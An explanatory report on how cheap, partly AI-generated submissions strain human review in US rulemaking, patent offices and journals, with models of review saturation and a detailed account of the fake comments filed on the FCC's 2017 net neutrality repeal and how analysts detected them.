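# How machine-generated submissions overwhelm human review

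## How public comments and similar submissions are reviewed

Government agencies, courts, scientific journals and software projects accept submissions from strangers and rely on people to read them. The submissions waiting to be read form a review queue. For a long time, most of these queues stayed short because submissions took effort to write. A letter to an agency took an hour, and a journal manuscript took months. Software has removed much of that effort. A program can file thousands of form letters overnight, and a language model can word each one differently, while the office receiving them may still have the same few readers.

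The best-documented queue of this sort is in notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure US federal agencies use to make most of their regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. Agencies issue over 2,000 final rules a year on average, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Agencies may skip the comment stage for "good cause", such as an emergency.

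Most proposed rules receive very few comments. In a random sample of ten proposed tax rules in GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), one had received 11,050 comments and four had received five or fewer, including one that had received none. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), former officials who had to read comments themselves, find that the number of comments rarely reaches six figures.

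### One rule from proposal to final text

On 29 August 2023 the Treasury Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, proposed requiring brokers in digital assets, such as cryptocurrency exchanges, to report their customers' sales to the government. The notice, the IRS's *Gross Proceeds and Basis Reporting by Brokers and Determination of Amount Realized* (2023), filled 84 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It explained the draft rule and the legal authority for it, listed officials to call with questions, and announced a public hearing. Comments were due by 30 October, through the website Regulations.gov or on paper. Two months is a typical comment period. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) gives a general range of 30 to 60 days, with 180 days or more for some complex rules.

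Each comment went into the docket, the public file that holds a rulemaking's proposal, supporting documents and comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020) explains that Regulations.gov is the public website for a larger document system that agency staff work in. A comment leaves the review queue once somebody has read and judged it, but it stays in the docket.

Many commenters asked for more time, anything from a few weeks to several years. The IRS moved the deadline to 13 November, held the hearing the same day and refused a longer extension, although in practice it went on accepting late comments until noon on 5 April 2024. By then it had more than 44,000. Regulations.gov showed over 125,000, and the preamble to the IRS's final rule of the same title explains the gap: the website had added up how many submissions each sender claimed to be enclosing, whether or not the sender had enclosed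 them. (Until September 2026 a sender could enter any number up to 999,999, as Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, showed.)

The 2020 GAO report divides staff's work on public comments into phases. Staff first process the comments, which can include identifying duplicates, posting the comments online and passing them to the right colleagues. They then analyse them for anything relevant and substantive that might prompt a change in the rule. Finally, they draft responses and any revisions they have decided to make because of the comments.

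The IRS used litigation-support software to find duplicate and near-duplicate comments on the digital asset rule and to help staff categorise comments, for example by how responsive each was to the proposal. It has used this software on only about five proposed rules. Officials told GAO that reading comments by hand is sometimes quicker than loading them into the software and setting up accounts. Some commenters said that they had written with AI, and others complained that the agency was being "spammed" with AI-written text that would bury their own concerns. Officials agreed that AI had added to the number of comments and to the workload, but said that they had enough staff at the time and that the volume had not substantially changed their timetable. The final rule came out in July 2024, about eight months after the extended comment deadline, which is consistent with their account.

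The IRS published its response to the comments as a long preamble to the final rule, arranged by issue. Several commenters wanted a narrower definition of "digital asset" that would exclude non-fungible tokens (digital certificates for individual items) or anything people do not hold as an investment. The IRS declined because it found nothing in the statute or its legislative history to suggest that Congress intended such a narrow definition. Many others wanted to exempt stablecoins, tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. The IRS kept stablecoins in the definition but acknowledged that reporting every sale would produce a very large number of reports, many on sales with no significant gain or loss.

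Other objections changed the text. The proposal would have required brokers to report each transaction's time, identification code and digital address. The final rule dropped these reporting requirements, according to *Digital asset broker reporting rules finalized*, a summary by the accounting firm Crowe, but for most transactions brokers must still collect the codes and addresses and keep them for seven years.

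In the preamble, the IRS attributes objections to "one comment" or "numerous comments", and an objection raised once can get as reasoned an answer as one raised by many. For example, one commenter asked the IRS to define "cryptographically secured distributed ledger", and the agency replied that the term needed no clarification and that the suggested wording might let future technology escape the rule. The agency used the total number of comments once, to defend its deadline, arguing that 44,000 comments showed that people had had enough time to write.

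That December, the IRS (2024) published a second final rule based on the same proposal. Congress passed a resolution disapproving it, and the IRS (2025) removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations the following July. The resolution did not affect the July 2024 rule.

Changes like those Crowe describes are common, at least according to the agencies. For its 2020 report, GAO surveyed 52 offices at ten agencies that receive many comments. Forty-nine said comments had led to substantive changes in at least some of their final rules between 2013 and 2017, and 24 of those said this was true of most or all of their rules.

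### What the law requires of the reader

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs public comments on proposed rules. Section 553(c), as reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires an agency to let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". The agency must then consider "the relevant matter presented" and publish, with the rule, a concise general statement of the rule's basis and purpose.

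The Act does not mention replying to comments. Courts added that requirement, and *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how. For decades, judges treated an unanswered major objection as evidence that the agency had not reasoned properly, which is a ground for striking down a rule as arbitrary. In 2015, the Supreme Court described replying as a step in the procedure, writing in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". Levin concedes that this is not the most natural reading of the text but defends it, partly because having to write an answer makes it more likely that someone has considered the comment. Courts no longer accept an agency's bare assurance that it considered every comment.

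An agency must consider all relevant matter but answer only significant comments. Courts commonly call a comment significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require changing the rule. An agency need not answer a comment that is obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. Judges disagree about how to apply these tests. Levin describes two appeals courts that examined the same comment, in which a land conservancy warned about a tax rule on donated easements. One held that the Treasury's answer was too cursory. The other held that no answer was needed, because the comment left the Treasury to guess how its general concerns related to the provision in question.

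In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned response to one objection. Four dissenting justices argued that only one comment in a voluminous set of filings had raised it, and ambiguously at best. Levin treats the decision as a warning about how aggressively courts should enforce the duty to respond to comments. For the staff who read comments, the decision makes skimming risky, because an objection that could block a rule may appear in only one letter among thousands.

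The number of comments has no comparable legal force. No statute requires agencies to count comments as votes, and Marcum and Paine point out that the Act does not require them to consider volume at all. In a guide for the public, the Office of the Federal Register goes further and says that an agency may not base its final rule on how many comments favour or oppose it, though it also warns readers not to use the guide for legal decisions. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, left the question open in its recommendations on handling large volumes of comments. It seems settled that a large volume does not reduce an agency's obligations under the Act, which IRS officials told GAO are the same however many comments arrive.

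### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

Those recommendations, in the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), define the standard terms for three kinds of comments that cause agencies trouble. Mass comments are "comments submitted in large volumes by members of the public", including organised campaigns of identical or nearly identical letters. Computer-generated comments are those "whose substantive content has been generated by computer software rather than by humans". Falsely attributed comments are "comments attributed to people who did not submit them".

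The definitions concern different facts about a comment (how many came with it, what wrote it, whose name is on it), so a comment can meet any one of them alone. Imagine that an agency proposes a speed limit for boats in an estuary:

- An angling club emails its members a paragraph of support, and 9,000 of them send it in under their own names. These are mass comments, but a person wrote the paragraph and every signature is honest.
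- A marina owner asks a chatbot for objections to the speed limit and files the result, unread, under her own name. Her comment is computer-generated, but there is only one of it and she did submit it.
- A man types out his own complaint and signs it with his neighbour's name. His comment is falsely attributed and nothing else.

One campaign can involve mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments at once, but ACUS cautions against treating the three alike. It has repeatedly endorsed wide public participation and does not regard mass comments as a problem in themselves. They are laborious to process, and its advice on them is mostly about grouping duplicates. Computer-generated comments may mislead an agency, and they raise a legal question because the Act invites comments from "interested persons". False attribution can harm the person whose name is used, and it may be a crime.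 It is also hard to notice, because agencies do not have to verify who commenters are. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies. Between 5% and 30% of them, depending on the agency, said they had not made the comment.

AI writing aids have made the second definition hard to apply. Suppose the marina owner had given the chatbot two objections of her own and asked for a polished letter, and the chatbot had added a third that she read, agreed with and kept. Software wrote nearly all the words, but the substance is partly hers. The ACUS wording treats software and humans as alternatives, so it doesn't cover this mixture. In November 2024, Richard Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, used a broader definition that covers comments generated "in part or in full" by a computer tool. That includes the marina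 owner's letter, but it also puts her in the same category as a program that files ten thousand letters on no one's behalf. Revesz himself said AI might help newcomers to rulemaking draft their comments.

GAO notes that ACUS was writing before the public had routine access to such tools. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) reported that ACUS has since returned to the subject, advertising in April 2026 for consultants on a project about processing public comments. IRS staff cannot reliably apply either definition, because the agency has no way to identify comments that people wrote with AI. The agency's lawyers say staff must consider and address a unique comment whether or not a machine produced it.

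### Other review queues

Outside rulemaking, reviewers have different judgements to make. Someone handling a consumer complaint must decide whether it describes a real dealing with the company it names and whether the company should put something right. Software maintainers who receive a vulnerability report must work out whether the reported security flaw exists and whether an attacker could exploit it. An editor decides whether a scientific manuscript deserves the time of expert referees, who then judge whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Some legislatures let people sign in before a hearing to register as for or against a bill without giving a reason. These sign-ins contain the least to read, so the main things left to decide are whether a real person is behind each name and how much weight the tally deserves.

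## When submissions exceed the capacity to review them

A review queue is in saturation when reviewing every submission properly would take more hours than the reviewers have. To test for it, let λ be the number of submissions that arrive in a week, t the hours that a proper review of one of them takes, and C the hours of competent attention available in a week. Then

load = λt / C

When the load is below 1, reviewers keep up, apart from occasional backlogs when many submissions arrive together. When it is above 1, reviewers who still spend t hours on each item finish C/t items a week, and the backlog grows by λ − C/t items a week. If they instead review everything that arrives, they can spend only C/λ hours on each item.

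Suppose a journal receives 50 manuscripts a week, each needs four hours of review, and its reviewers have 160 hours a week between them. The manuscripts need 200 hours, so the load is 1.25. If the reviewers spend the full four hours on each manuscript, they finish 40 a week and fall behind by ten. After a year, 520 manuscripts are waiting, and an author who submits then can expect to wait 13 weeks, the backlog divided by the weekly output (Little's law). The reviewers could instead spend 3.2 hours on each manuscript and have no backlog. Someone who looked only at waiting times would then think the journal was better run, even though each manuscript was getting less review than it needed.

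Comments on a docket arrive more or less as one batch, so the calculation is simpler. At five minutes each, the 44,821 comments posted on the digital asset rule would take about 3,735 hours to read, or 31 weeks for four people reading 30 hours a week. The IRS told GAO that it had enough staff. The five minutes is an assumption that heavily affects the result. At one minute each, the same four people would finish in about six weeks, and at twenty minutes they would need more than two years. So nobody can tell from the number of comments alone whether a docket has more than its readers can handle.

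Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on patent offices, courts and journals, uses the same condition and adds that t varies enormously. A patent application with three claims and ten pages is far less work than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Naito also divides the work on each item into identifying what kind of statement it contains, judging it, and responding. Responding matters in rulemaking, where a good comment can take longer than a bad one because the agency has to answer it. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis because institutions have not yet measured their capacity this way.

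### How comment volume has grown

The rate of submissions, λ, has risen steeply on Regulations.gov. Marcum and Paine analysed 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 rulemaking dockets. The yearly average was about 46,000 comments in 2000–2007, 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. Agencies did not open more dockets to match, so the growth came from more comments per docket. Some of the early rise is an artefact, because agencies moved their rulemaking onto the site gradually and dated older material inconsistently.

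Marcum and Paine find that comments follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few dockets attract an enormous share of the total, and that the tail has grown heavier over time. The distribution is roughly a power law, in which the number of dockets above a given size shrinks by a constant factor each time the size doubles. A strict power law doesn't fit recent years, though, and a lognormal curve fits the tail about as well. For agency staffing, the unevenness matters more than the choice of curve. The mean is about 317 comments per docket, and an office staffed for the mean would have little to do on most rules and far too much on a few.

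None of this shows that machines wrote the comments. Mendelson (2012) describes large volumes of comments from before text generators, including about 670,000 on whether to list the polar bear as a threatened species, 43,000 of them letters and postcards, and more than a million on the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) 2003 rules on media ownership. Most of the 2016–2025 period had passed before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, although a ten-year average cannot show how much of the growth came afterwards. The timing of a surge in Japanese patent applications is more suggestive of AI use. According to Naito, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI.

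### Four kinds of harm

Delays, reviews in name only, and the loss of good submissions among bad ones all result from having more submissions than reviewers can handle. People often complain about these problems together with false impressions of public opinion, but those can arise even when reviewers have time to spare.

Delay is the easiest effect to notice, because the people waiting complain. It does real damage when a decision, such as an urgent court order, loses its value with time.

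Nominal review is harder to see. The best evidence on what happens when reviewers get less time per item comes from patents. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied 1.4 million US applications. The Patent Office expects examiners to work faster when it promotes them. In artificial intelligence, an examiner at a junior pay grade gets 45.1 hours for an application and one at the top grade gets 23.4. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random, so the researchers could follow the same examiner through successive promotions and compare decisions on similar applications. As the time fell by about half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to justify. The share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Owners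 were generally less likely to renew the resulting patents, and other patents cited them less often.

The most senior promotions also free examiners from having a colleague check their decisions, which might by itself make them more lenient. Other promotions cut review time without changing supervision, which helped Frakes and Wasserman separate the two effects. The study cannot show that a surge in applications leads an office to cut review time, because the Patent Office had cut it by rule.

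The examiners erred towards granting because the office presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who finds no ground for rejection is legally required to grant it. But when an agency takes comments on a draft rule, hurried reading favours the draft, because a comment that an official skims and sets aside doesn't change it.

Reviewers may start checking less without any decision by their managers. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a person who checks only the AI outputs that look risky enough, because other tasks are waiting. As the queue grows, each minute of checking delays more work, so an output has to look riskier before the person checks it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex, and warns that this can go unnoticed long before any visible failure.

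An office's own statistics can also hide the problem. Suppose 5% of 1,000 items contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. They catch 40 and miss ten. If the volume triples and the catch rate falls to 40%, they catch 60 and miss 90. The office's records would show that reviewers caught more errors than before, but would not include the 90 they missed until those errors harmed someone.

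Good submissions get lost when reviewers who cannot read everything rely on signs such as the sender's affiliation or reputation. Naito points out that this puts senders who lack those signs at a disadvantage. A careful objection from an unknown fisherman then fares worse than a weak one from a well-known law firm. A reviewer with enough time would have found the fisherman's letter among any number of poor submissions.

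The public can get a false impression of public opinion even when reviewers are not overloaded. Many news outlets reported that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, had received 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* argues that the true number was probably close to the 50,000 or so already posted, because senders could inflate the website's counter. If that is right, about 450,000 of the reported comments did not exist. No one had to read them, but the inflated count still misled newspaper readers about how many people had written in.

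### The argument that review becomes nominal

People who worry about these queues tend to reason, more or less explicitly, as follows:

1. Producing a submission costs far less than reviewing it.
2. Review capacity grows slowly.
3. A reviewer must open a submission to learn what it is worth.
4. Senders gain from sending more.

Therefore review becomes nominal.

In the formula, λ rises because submissions are cheap to produce and submitters gain from volume, C stays low because capacity grows slowly, and t cannot shrink without harm because every submission must be opened. The conclusion also assumes that the institution will not let submissions wait, a condition missing from the list. A court with no deadline can build up a backlog and still read each filing with care, but an agency that wants to issue its rule before an election probably will not do so.

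Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* that the effort of writing a plausible scientific paper used to filter out much unreliable work before review, and that AI has reduced that effort without making checking correspondingly easier. Checking is slow because an author compresses an argument into prose, and the reviewer has to find the claims and the evidence for each, recover the unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claims.

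However, much of what takes little effort to write also takes little effort to dismiss, and AI can be used to check papers as well as to write them. Ma replies that a better text generator lets one person produce many more papers, whereas reviewers have to apply a better checking tool to each paper in turn. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research, can also keep using unreliable generators however good the best ones become. This reply is persuasive about the number of submissions, but less so about how much more work it takes to review a paper than to produce one. Ma relies partly on tests showing that automated checkers miss most serious errors, and such results quickly go out of date. In fields where a program can verify the whole result, as with a formal mathematical proof, production may no longer take much less effort than review. Identity checks make it harder to submit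 papers in bulk, because each extra submission requires another real person.

**Slow-growing capacity.** Naito shows that the time before an office is saturated depends heavily on how fast its load grows. If the load grows by a fraction g each year while capacity stays fixed, an office with s times the capacity it now needs reaches saturation after ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years. With twice the necessary capacity and 30% growth, that is 2.6 years, and each doubling of the staff adds another 2.6. At 15% growth, the original staff would have had about five years. The result assumes that load grows at a steady compound rate, and the bursts on Regulations.gov don't fit that pattern well.

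Capacity can also shrink. In March 2025, Bloomberg Tax's *Private Sector Prioritizes Tax Rule Comments to Shrinking IRS* reported that the IRS had laid off thousands of workers and planned to cut up to half its workforce. But staff size is a choice, whether the staff is shrinking or growing slowly. Jotwell, a site on which legal scholars review new research, describes an estimate that giving patent examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation costs. User fees would pay for the extra time. An agency that charges nothing for comments has no such income, and neither does a journal that relies on volunteers, so the objection that staff size is a choice is much stronger for patents.

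Using AI to read submissions is the other way to add capacity. In *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a model of journals, this helps only if the gain in capacity and screening exceeds the extra human work from submissions that easy generation draws in. For the journal with 160 reviewer hours, an AI assistant that cuts each review from four hours to three lowers the load from 1.25 to about 0.94. If submissions also rise from 50 a week to 67, the load returns to about 1.25.

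In rulemaking, the gains from submitting many comments are doubtful. Of the more than one million comments on the 2003 media ownership rules, 99.9% were opposed, yet Mendelson notes that the FCC kept to its position. A campaign may still want the press coverage that a large number attracts, or may believe that large numbers are persuasive. Researchers have a plainer motive for submitting many papers, since each acceptance helps their careers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) simulates authors who can write either to get accepted or to discover something. When those writing for acceptance produce two papers for every one by the others, writing for acceptance becomes attractive even if reviewers remain careful, so better reviewing alone does not remove the incentive.

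Careless reviewing makes the overload worse. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models authors who submit to an elite journal only if the chance of acceptance times the reward exceeds the cost of submitting. If the reward is five times the cost, authors who rate their chances below 20% don't submit. If it is ten times the cost, the cut-off drops to 10%. Extra submissions force editors to use less accurate reviewers or to ask more of the good ones. Decisions become more random, which gives weaker papers a better chance and leads more of their authors to submit. A journal that responds to overload by reviewing less carefully may therefore raise its own submission rate, λ. Limiting submissions or removing the reward changes the conditions that lead authors to submit. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program,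 removed the reward when they stopped paying for reports of security flaws.

**The need to open everything.** Reviewers don't need to open every copy if duplicates are grouped, because a reader who has judged one of 9,000 identical form letters has judged them all. Sampling can answer questions about the whole pile, such as what share of the comments is fake, but it misses a decisive objection in any letter left unread. The most serious challenge to the need to open everything is that reviewers have always judged submissions partly from the outside. Editors turn away manuscripts after a quick look, and a long technical comment with proper references suggests that its author knows the subject. If such signs are reliable, reviewers can save their hours for the submissions that deserve them. A recent economic model examines whether the signs stay reliable once anyone can produce them easily.

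### The Verification Bottleneck

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) starts with the rise in submissions to the publisher Elsevier, which grew by about 20% in 2025 to more than 4.2 million. It also cites data from one large submission system, where the share of review invitations that people accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Achim's model keeps the number of researchers fixed and leaves out the rise in submissions, so the harm it describes comes from what the editor can no longer infer.

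Each researcher in the model knows how good their own project is, but the editor sees only its scope, roughly how broad and ambitious the submission is. Submissions with more scope take more effort to produce and usually take longer to review. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine submissions of each scope, and tries to maximize "verified value", the scientific contribution that review is expected to establish. Researchers want verified value too, but weigh it against the effort of producing the work. Reviewers are volunteers who give more hours when they expect each hour to establish more. AI reduces the effort needed to produce a submission of a given scope, but doesn't change the burden of an hour of reviewing.

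Scope works as a filter only while it is expensive. Suppose the editor has one track for ambitious projects and another for modest ones. A researcher with a weak project stays on the modest track as long as

gain from the ambitious track ≤ extra cost of producing an ambitious submission.

If a researcher with a weak project would gain 10 by imitating an ambitious one, but doing so would take extra effort equivalent to 12, the researcher has no reason to switch. If AI cuts that extra effort to 4, imitation becomes worthwhile. The editor can respond by demanding still more scope from ambitious projects, which uses up reviewers' time, or by reducing the gain to 4. To reduce the gain, reviewers examine strong work less than it deserves and weak work more, so that researchers with weak projects have less reason to switch. Achim proves that holding the gain at any fixed level, while still verifying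 something of value on the ambitious track, eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

The main theorem shows that, beyond some level of technology, making submissions even easier to produce can only reduce the amount of verified knowledge or leave it unchanged, even if the editor always chooses the best available policy. Reviewers see that an hour of their time verifies less, so they offer fewer hours, which increases the loss. The decline never stops under an additional assumption about which projects are quickest to verify. Without that assumption, the editor may end up treating everyone alike, and the decline then levels off. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge, so the loss comes entirely from the editor's declining ability to screen for quality.

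Achim cites one piece of evidence that real filters are failing in this way. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for manuscripts written by people, but a lower chance for those written with the help of language models. The theorem remains untested. Achim does not estimate where the threshold lies or whether any journal has passed it, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that AI leaves the effort of reviewing unchanged. When Achim instead lets checking become faster, verified knowledge rises or holds steady for any given production technology. Less verified knowledge also does not have to leave society worse off overall, because cheaper research saves money and effort.

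Achim's model weakens one objection to the four-premise argument, that reviewers can judge submissions by outward signs without opening them all. Those signs are useful only while they are hard to fake, and as submissions become easier to produce, the signs become easier to fake and the volume rises. Faked signs and high volume call for different remedies. A cap of one submission per author would do nothing in Achim's model, where nobody sends a second. Reliable information about quality before review would help, and beyond the threshold it becomes more valuable as production gets easier. A submission fee helps sort strong work from weak only if it rises with scope, because a flat fee gives a weak researcher no reason to choose the more modest track. Journal fees are typically flat. In a census of 500 economics journals that Achim cites, 22.6% charged for submission, with a median fee of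 $143.

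## The fake comments on net neutrality in 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadband, received over 22 million comments on a proposal to repeal its 2015 net neutrality rules. Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. The previous record was nearly 4 million comments, set in the 2014 proceeding that produced those rules.

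The office of New York Attorney General Letitia James counted the fake comments in a long investigation and published the results in May 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported for the Associated Press that a campaign funded by the broadband industry, which wanted the rules repealed, filed about 8.5 million of them in the names of real people. A 19-year-old student who wanted to keep the rules filed 7.7 million under invented names. Investigators could not establish who had sent another 1.6 million.

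### How the FCC accepted comments in bulk

The FCC runs its own filing system, separate from Regulations.gov. The FCC (2018) told Senate investigators that most individuals type a short comment into a web form. In 2016 it also added an interface that let automated programs file comments. For the net neutrality dockets, it invited people to compile comments in a spreadsheet, one per row, and upload it to a shared folder on Box.com, a file-storage service. Senders had to give a name and a postal address, but an email address was optional. The FCC had no procedure for validating identities or email addresses and set no limit on how many comments one sender could file. It said its policy emphasised "openness and ease of use".

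Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) downloaded 21.7 million comments for the Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality Contain Many*. Nearly 17,000 gave the sender's name as "Net Neutrality", and 7,513 gave the address example@example.com. Commenters could have their email addresses confirmed, but only 3% of comments had definitely gone through that step. About 57% came with either a disposable email address or one used on at least one other comment.

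Bulk filing also has honest uses, such as submitting half a million signatures that a group has collected. At 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July, the system recorded 475,482 comments in one second, almost all of them variations on a text from battleforthenet.com, a site that campaigned to keep the rules. Hitlin and colleagues read such bursts as a sign of automation but added that there is nothing inherently wrong with filing in bulk. A burst shows that somebody uploaded a batch, but not whether the people named in it had agreed to be included.

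### The broadband industry's campaign

Broadband for America, a group that represented AT&T, Comcast and other providers, organised the campaign for repeal. According to the New Statesman (2021), the group hoped that many comments would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured. TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021) puts the cost of generating and submitting the comments at $4.2 million, or about 49 cents each.

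The campaign paid lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details through online advertisements and sign-up pages and sell them to marketers, to show people its message, ask whether they wanted to comment, and record their details and consent. Many of these firms subcontracted the work, and ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* notes that one subcontractor did not operate the kind of sign-up site the job required. The firms mostly used names and addresses that they had bought or collected for other purposes months or years earlier, and falsely claimed that these people had agreed to comment.

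One advertising firm claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake* recounts that the Attorney General found none of them had agreed. The firm had copied about 1.4 million identities from records that a hacker had stolen and posted online in 2016. It took most of the rest, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied a year earlier for comments on a different FCC rule.

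BuzzFeed News had identified the firm as LCX Digital two years before, in *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, and its reporters' method is a good guide to detecting fake campaigns. They started with the Box.com uploads, because the FCC had kept a record of which account sent each file. Media Bridge, a political consultancy that had hired LCX to find commenters, had uploaded 1.9 million comments. The reporters checked large samples of the email addresses on Have I Been Pwned, a website that lists which addresses have appeared in known data breaches. In Media Bridge's files, 94% of the addresses had appeared in a single breach, at a company called Modern Business Solutions.

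Media Bridge replied that most Americans appear in some stolen database, so a high match rate only shows that the addresses are real. The match rate alone would not settle the matter, but no other large uploader's comments overlapped with that breach by more than 50%. The reporters also spot-checked 100 comments and found details copied exactly from the stolen records, including a street address with underscores in place of spaces. A comment from "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, gave the same address as his record in the breach. About 100,000 names and addresses had also appeared on comments in the earlier FCC proceeding on cable boxes. A year later, 99.9% of them reappeared on comments about net neutrality, a response rate that no mailing list gets.

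The firms' clients paid them to deliver names, so the firms gained from volume and had a reason to cheat even if the comments had no influence on the FCC. This makes the fourth premise of the argument about overload, that senders gain from sending more, easier to defend than if a change in the rule were the only reward.

The penalties fell on these firms. Three of them, Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence, settled in 2021 for a total of $4.4 million. Fluent, the largest, owed $3.7 million of that, according to Law&Crime, or roughly 77 cents for each of the approximately 4.8 million fake comments that Insurance Journal (2023) attributes to it. Three more firms settled in 2023. LCX and its principals agreed to pay $500,000 to New York and the San Diego District Attorney, or about 33 cents per comment, and Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay a combined $115,000. Press accounts don't give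 LCX's fee, so it is unclear whether the firm lost money on the work.

The broadband companies that funded the campaign paid no penalty. The Attorney General found that its organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and did not conclude that they had broken New York law. Such knowledge would have been hard to prove, because several layers of contractors separated the companies from the people copying names.

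### The student's comments

According to TidBITS, the student combined a website that generates fake names with a disposable email service and automated the rest with software, so he needed no contractors or stolen data. BuzzFeed News describes nearly 8 million comments that repeated the same sentence in support of the rules, with email addresses from FakeMailGenerator.com. The names were plausible, but many of the street addresses listed streets that don't exist in the cities given.

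These comments were easy to recognise as fake because the text never varied and the email domains belonged to a known provider of throwaway accounts. Yet the FCC's system accepted them all, and one teenager produced nearly as many comments as an industry campaign with a budget of millions. This is an extreme case of the first premise, that producing a submission takes far less effort than reviewing it. Even at one second per comment, a person would need over 2,100 hours to glance at all of the teenager's comments.

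In late 2017, researchers emailed a random sample of 450,000 commenters and asked whether they had filed the comment under their name. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) reports that 88% of those who replied about a comment for repeal said no, compared with 4% of those who replied about a comment for keeping the rules. Techdirt concluded that nearly all the comments for keeping the rules were real, but the Attorney General later showed that millions were not. An email survey can identify real people whose names were used without their permission, but it can't detect invented people because they never reply.

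Checking whether commenters' details are genuine has the opposite weakness. Next TV's *Cos. Working for ISP-Backed Group Scammed Net Neutrality Docket* reports that Broadband for America's own study of the docket found that 69.9% of comments favoured repeal once it excluded "fake and unverifiable" ones. Such a check would remove most of the student's work, but it would tend to keep comments in stolen names because the names, streets and email addresses were real.

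### What the early text analyses found

Data analysts had noticed the templates long before the Attorney General's report. In May 2017, when the docket held about 1.1 million comments, Jeffrey Fossett found that one text opposing the rules accounted for 440,000 of them. Fortune (2017) reports his estimate that 97% of the nearly 700,000 others supported the rules.

Jeff Kao's analysis, in HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017), found both exact copies of comments and copies that somebody had disguised. Kao first matched exact duplicates by computing a short digital fingerprint of every comment, which reduced more than 22 million comments to 2,955,182 different texts. He then converted each text into a list of numbers by averaging numerical representations of its words. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists, so he grouped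 texts whose lists were close together, which produced nearly 150 clusters. Fewer than 800,000 comments, 3–4% of the total, were neither duplicates nor members of a cluster.

The largest cluster in favour of repeal held 1.3 million comments, and hardly any two were the same. Kao lined them up and saw that each followed the same sequence of phrases with synonyms swapped in, as in a mail merge. Multiplying the number of options at each blank gives the number of possible comments. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020), an analysis from the Technology Policy Institute, gives the example of a template with six blanks and 3, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4 options for them, which can produce 1,440 different comments. The template Kao found must have allowed far more, because no version appeared more than twice among the 1.3 million. The program sometimes made grammatical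 errors. One recurring phrase called the rules "a exploitation of the open Internet", presumably because the template had fixed the article before the program chose the noun.

A template does not prove fraud. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* points out that a real person might pick the words for each blank and sign the result, and some advocacy websites do offer supporters a choice of phrases. In this case, the link to identities settled the question, when BuzzFeed News found the generated sentences Kao had identified among the comments that Media Bridge had uploaded.

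The Pew researchers grouped comments only if their characters were nearly identical, a stricter test than Kao's, and found 6% of the docket unique. That would be about 1.3 million comments, more than Kao found, which is expected because their method is worse at catching synonyms. Their list of the most common texts is harder to accept because it omits the student's sentence, which should have come first if BuzzFeed News is right that it appeared nearly 8 million times. Six of the top seven texts on the list opposed net neutrality, and the most common, the battleforthenet.com letter, appeared 2.8 million times.

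Kao also read 1,000 comments drawn at random from his 800,000. Three clearly favoured repeal, so he estimated that 99.7% of people who had written their own comment wanted to keep the rules (between about 99.1% and 99.9%, allowing for sampling error). The estimate is sound for those writers, but their views may not match those of the wider public, because they had chosen to write, many after the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to do so.

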